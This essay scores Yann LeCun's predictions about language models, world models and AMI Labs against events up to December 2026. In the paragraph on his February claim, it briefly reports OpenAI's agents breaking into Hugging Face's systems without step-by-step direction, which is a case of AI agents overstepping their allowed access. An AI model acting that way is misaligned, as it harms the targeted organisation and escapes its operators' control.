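In *Yann LeCun*, a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun called learning by filling in missing words or video "our best shot", but said nobody had really succeeded in doing it with video. He also believed that language models, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table moves a phone lying on it, because everybody knows this and so no text explains it.

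GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered questions of this kind correctly. A model can infer the rule from the many texts that take it for granted, such as a story in which someone bumps a table and the wine spills, even if LeCun was right that few texts spell it out.

鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese report on a 2026 interview, includes one of his newer examples, the question of whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many language models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too. Such mistakes show that the models still misjudge everyday situations, but after the phone example they are weak evidence about what a model can never learn.

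In March 2023, in slides for a debate at New York University, LeCun called autoregressive language models doomed. (Autoregressive means that the model produces one token at a time, each based on those before it.) If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired. A coding agent that runs its tests does repair errors, and if it fixed 999 of every 1,000, the effective rate would be one in a million and a 10,000-token answer would be right 99% of the time. The argument therefore applies best where an agent can't check its work.

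LeCun made his clearest dated forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He said the current kind of language model had a shelf life of three to five years, and that within five years nobody in their right mind would still use one, at least not as the central component of an AI system. That December, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025), he said of the plan to reach superintelligence by scaling up language models, "It's just never going to work."

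In 2026 he made many more statements, few of them with deadlines:

- In February, at a summit in India, he said that agentic systems "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions, and LLMs cannot do this", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.
- In June, at the VivaTech conference, he sounded milder. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he allowed that better language models could be one path, though a slow one. He hoped for a complete change in how people design intelligent systems, but warned that human-level AI was "not going to happen next year."
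- In July, at the RAISE summit in Paris, he repeated that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports.
- In September, at the computer vision conference ECCV, he told researchers to stop working on language models and on generative models in general. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of the talk, he asked where the all-purpose household robot was, and the Level 5 car, which would drive itself anywhere without a person ready to take over.

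The nearest deadline is in the Taiwanese report, where LeCun said that by early 2027 everybody will find it obvious that AI needs a new paradigm, though possibly nobody will have the solution by then. Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a summary of his interview with the investor Jacob Effron, adds two milestones for his own approach. He expected a general method for training hierarchical models on many kinds of data within a year, and demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and health care within 12 to 18 months. The summary seems to be machine-generated, so his exact wording may have been more cautious.

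### Three meanings of "replace"

World models could replace language models by doing the same tasks better, by becoming the central component of AI systems, or by becoming more widely used. One of these could happen without the others. For example, a company might use a language model a million times a day to write letters and a world model once a day to run a furnace.

LeCun mostly forecasts the second. According to the Taiwanese report, he wants world models and language models to divide the work, rather than world models replacing language models altogether. A language model would handle language, code and mathematics, a world model would predict the effects of actions, and a third layer would hold the costs and safety limits. A household robot built this way would use the language model to understand "clear the table" and the other two layers to do it.

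"Central" is hard to measure, but one test is to remove a part and see how much performance drops. H-WM, the robot system in which a language model orders skills, gained far more from the language model's sequence than from the predicted representations added to it. By this measure, the language model was the more important part, even though the system included a world model.

The table scores the forecasts as of early December 2026.

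| Forecast | Deadline | What would count as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models never learn that a phone moves with its table (2022) | None | Models keep getting it wrong | Failed within about a year |
| Autoregressive models are doomed because errors add up (2023) | None | Long outputs stay unreliable | Failed where the model can check its work, open elsewhere |
| Language models are no longer the central component (January 2025) | January 2030 | Most new AI systems have something else at the centre | Not yet due |
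| Language models cannot support agents (February 2026) | None, since it describes the present | No working agents built on them | Failed as worded |
| Everyone sees the need for a new paradigm (2026) | Early 2027 | Leading developers say so, or move their spending | Not yet due |
| A general training method for hierarchical models (2026) | 2027 | One recipe that works on video and other data | Not yet due |
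| Demonstrations in robotics, industry and health care (2026) | 2027 or early 2028 | Working demonstrations | Not yet due |

The table is a little unfair to LeCun, because a claim that something will never happen can be proven wrong but never confirmed. The four forecasts with deadlines are all still open.

LeCun's February claim that agents cannot exist if they can't foresee consequences is also too strong as worded. He has a case if he meant that such agents are unreliable, but they do exist. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing each step. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." That is hard to reconcile with the view that such agents cannot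 exist.

The early-2027 forecast looks likely to fail. On 2 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a language model for coding and for agents that work alone on long tasks. Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026) reports that Amazon built the infrastructure for it from scratch in 11 months and plans larger models. In Amazon's own tests, on tasks from its businesses, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were a generation behind the best closed models. Two weeks before Ergo's release, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a model for coding and science. If companies thought a new paradigm was obviously needed, they probably wouldn't be starting new language models, unless they were hedging.

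Some companies are hedging. Amazon also invests in Odyssey, which builds world models. This evidence suggests that companies are adding world models to what they already buy, not replacing language models in any of the three senses.

LeCun has suggested that language models may not be economically sustainable. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports that he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless the AI laboratories raise their prices, but named no date. For now, competition seems to be pushing prices down. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, and says that a task on the same benchmark costs about 10% less with Ergo than with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

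### AMI Labs

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Hindustan Times attributes his departure to differences with Zuckerberg over the direction of research. But LeCun said at VivaTech that the project had begun inside Meta's research laboratory with Zuckerberg's support, and that conditions worsened when the company turned to catching up with its competitors.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs (for Advanced Machine Intelligence), announced a seed round of $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, the investors include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-care company Nabla, AMI's first partner. LeBrun said that AMI starts from fundamental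 research and is not the kind of company that releases a product in three months.

LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had no product or research result of its own at launch. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, which was developed outside AMI. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and answers questions about images and video by predicting representations of the text. It reportedly performed as well as the best vision-language models of 2 billion parameters and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn representations into words.

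According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company had about a dozen people and no product in early June. In July its research chief, Pascale Fung, presented V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and VL-JEPA as the team's main results. The first two date from the team's years at Meta. H-JEPA followed in October. It is the closest yet to the hierarchical training method that LeCun promised within a year, but it still needs recorded actions and has not controlled a real robot.

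AMI has published research at a good pace for its size but has no reported sales. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* noted in March that LeCun gave no date for a first model. In Seoul on 12 October he was still arguing for developing world models, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. AMI expects fundamental research to take years, so it is roughly on schedule, and its results can't yet show whether its bet on world models is right.

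LeBrun's forecast has held up better than most of LeCun's. In March he predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. By September the Chinese transcript's editors counted four rival approaches called world models: video generation, 3D scenes, physics simulators, and JEPA. The video company Runway was using the term for software that draws user interfaces.

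### What robot makers use

The loose use of the term "world model" makes the forecast harder to judge, because the world models that robot makers have adopted are mostly not the kind LeCun wants. Robot makers use these models in at least two ways.

One use of world models is to produce data or test environments. This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* attributes roboticists' interest in world models to this use, since recording enough real-world data is expensive or impossible. Reactor, which sells software for running world models, offers to test a robot's program inside generated scenes so developers don't have to build each scene by hand, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

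The other use is to give the robot's controller a head start. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, describes two makers of humanoid-robot systems:

- 1X trains a model on internet video and then on footage from a person's point of view. A second model turns its prediction of what should happen next into robot movements.
- Generalist mixes ideas from world models and vision-language-action models. It trains on about 500,000 hours of people doing everyday tasks, recorded with devices that they wear.

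In September, Runway released Praxis-1, an open model that starts from video prediction and that robot developers then train for their own machines. Standard Bots is working to put it on the robot arms it makes. This account comes from an essay by Runway's co-chief executive, Germanidis, that the company sponsored (*Runway*), so it is better evidence of intent than of performance.

Odyssey's model, Odyssey-3, generates interactive scenes from a description. According to Inc. Russia, the company claims that controllers built on the model ran several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and that the robots recovered from failed grasps, which the demonstrations did not include. The public preview only generates scenes, and using the model in robots needs more work. Odyssey-3 scored 66.1 on a physics test in a single run, using the best of eight videos for each task, but the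 test's rules require four runs. Without selecting the best videos, it averaged 63.4.

Runway and Odyssey both build on models that generate video, an approach LeCun told his ECCV audience to give up. If robots in 2030 run on such models, his forecast that world models would replace language models will have come true only in name, because these models predict pixels, which he argued against.

He also says that vision-language-action models have basically failed. The Taiwanese report cites in support a 2025 study, *VLATest*, in which seven such models lost much of their success rate when the lighting or camera angle changed. JEPA planners have the same weakness, as the tests with recoloured backgrounds showed. On Franka arms, the vision-language-action model π₀.₅ lost to HWM and RoboJEPA on some tasks and matched or beat them on others. "Failed" is therefore too strong, though HWM's much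 smaller training set supports LeCun's complaint that vision-language-action models need too much data.

### Whether gains in text and code count

LeCun's defenders can accept everything that language models did in 2026 and still argue that it doesn't bear on his claim. According to The News International, he told *Wired* that language models are becoming really good at generating code, but that this will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". Code and mathematics consist of discrete symbols, and a program can check the answers, but physical work such as cooking in a kitchen has neither advantage.

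Fung made this case with test scores at the machine-learning conference ICML in July. They come from 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, a Chinese transcript of her talk:

| Test | What it covers | People | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPhy | Physical reasoning by agents in simulation | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| IntPhys 2 | Whether objects behave possibly or impossibly | Nearly perfect | 55.6% |
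| PhysBench | Questions about objects, relations and motion | 95.9% | Under 52% |
| PAI-Bench | Questions about robot and driving video | 93.2% | About 65% |
| WorldPrediction | Choosing or ordering the steps of an activity | Nearly perfect | 50% |

These gaps are large, and they matter more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot that misjudges friction can break something. But one of the models Fung named, GPT-4o, was already two years old, so the scores may understate what the newest models can do. On IntPhys 2, JEPA models did better than the general models but worse than people. Xie and Alanwar found that V-JEPA 2's predictor often loses track of a ball within a fraction of a second after it goes out of sight.

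LeCun's other argument is about the amount of data. He estimates that all public text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. A child awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for 16,000 hours by age four and has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the largest language model has taken in from text, and LeCun concludes that text can't be enough.

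The comparison counts bytes, though, and most of the bytes in vision are redundant because neighbouring moments are nearly identical. It is also weaker evidence for world models than it seems. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old, and the planner built on it still failed at most of its box grasps. If the amount of video were what machines lacked, it should have done better. A defender could answer that children also act on what they see, and that V-JEPA 2 was trained on short, low-resolution clips. Both points are fair, but they concern how a system learns from data rather than how much data it gets.

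Critics' second reply uses LeCun's own definition of intelligence. At ECCV he said that intelligence is how fast a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn, not how much it knows. The ARC-AGI-3 games test how fast a system learns a new task, and the best score of a system built on a language model rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. If such systems could not learn new tasks quickly, their scores should have stayed near zero.

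LeCun's claim has held up best for physical tasks, which the games leave out. A hand gripping a cup has to deal with friction and weight, which pictures don't show. The tests he proposes, a robot that does housework and a car that drives anywhere, would cover such tasks, but nobody has passed them with either world models or language models. He says the cars that come closest to driving themselves rely on a lot of engineering, including hand-built world models.
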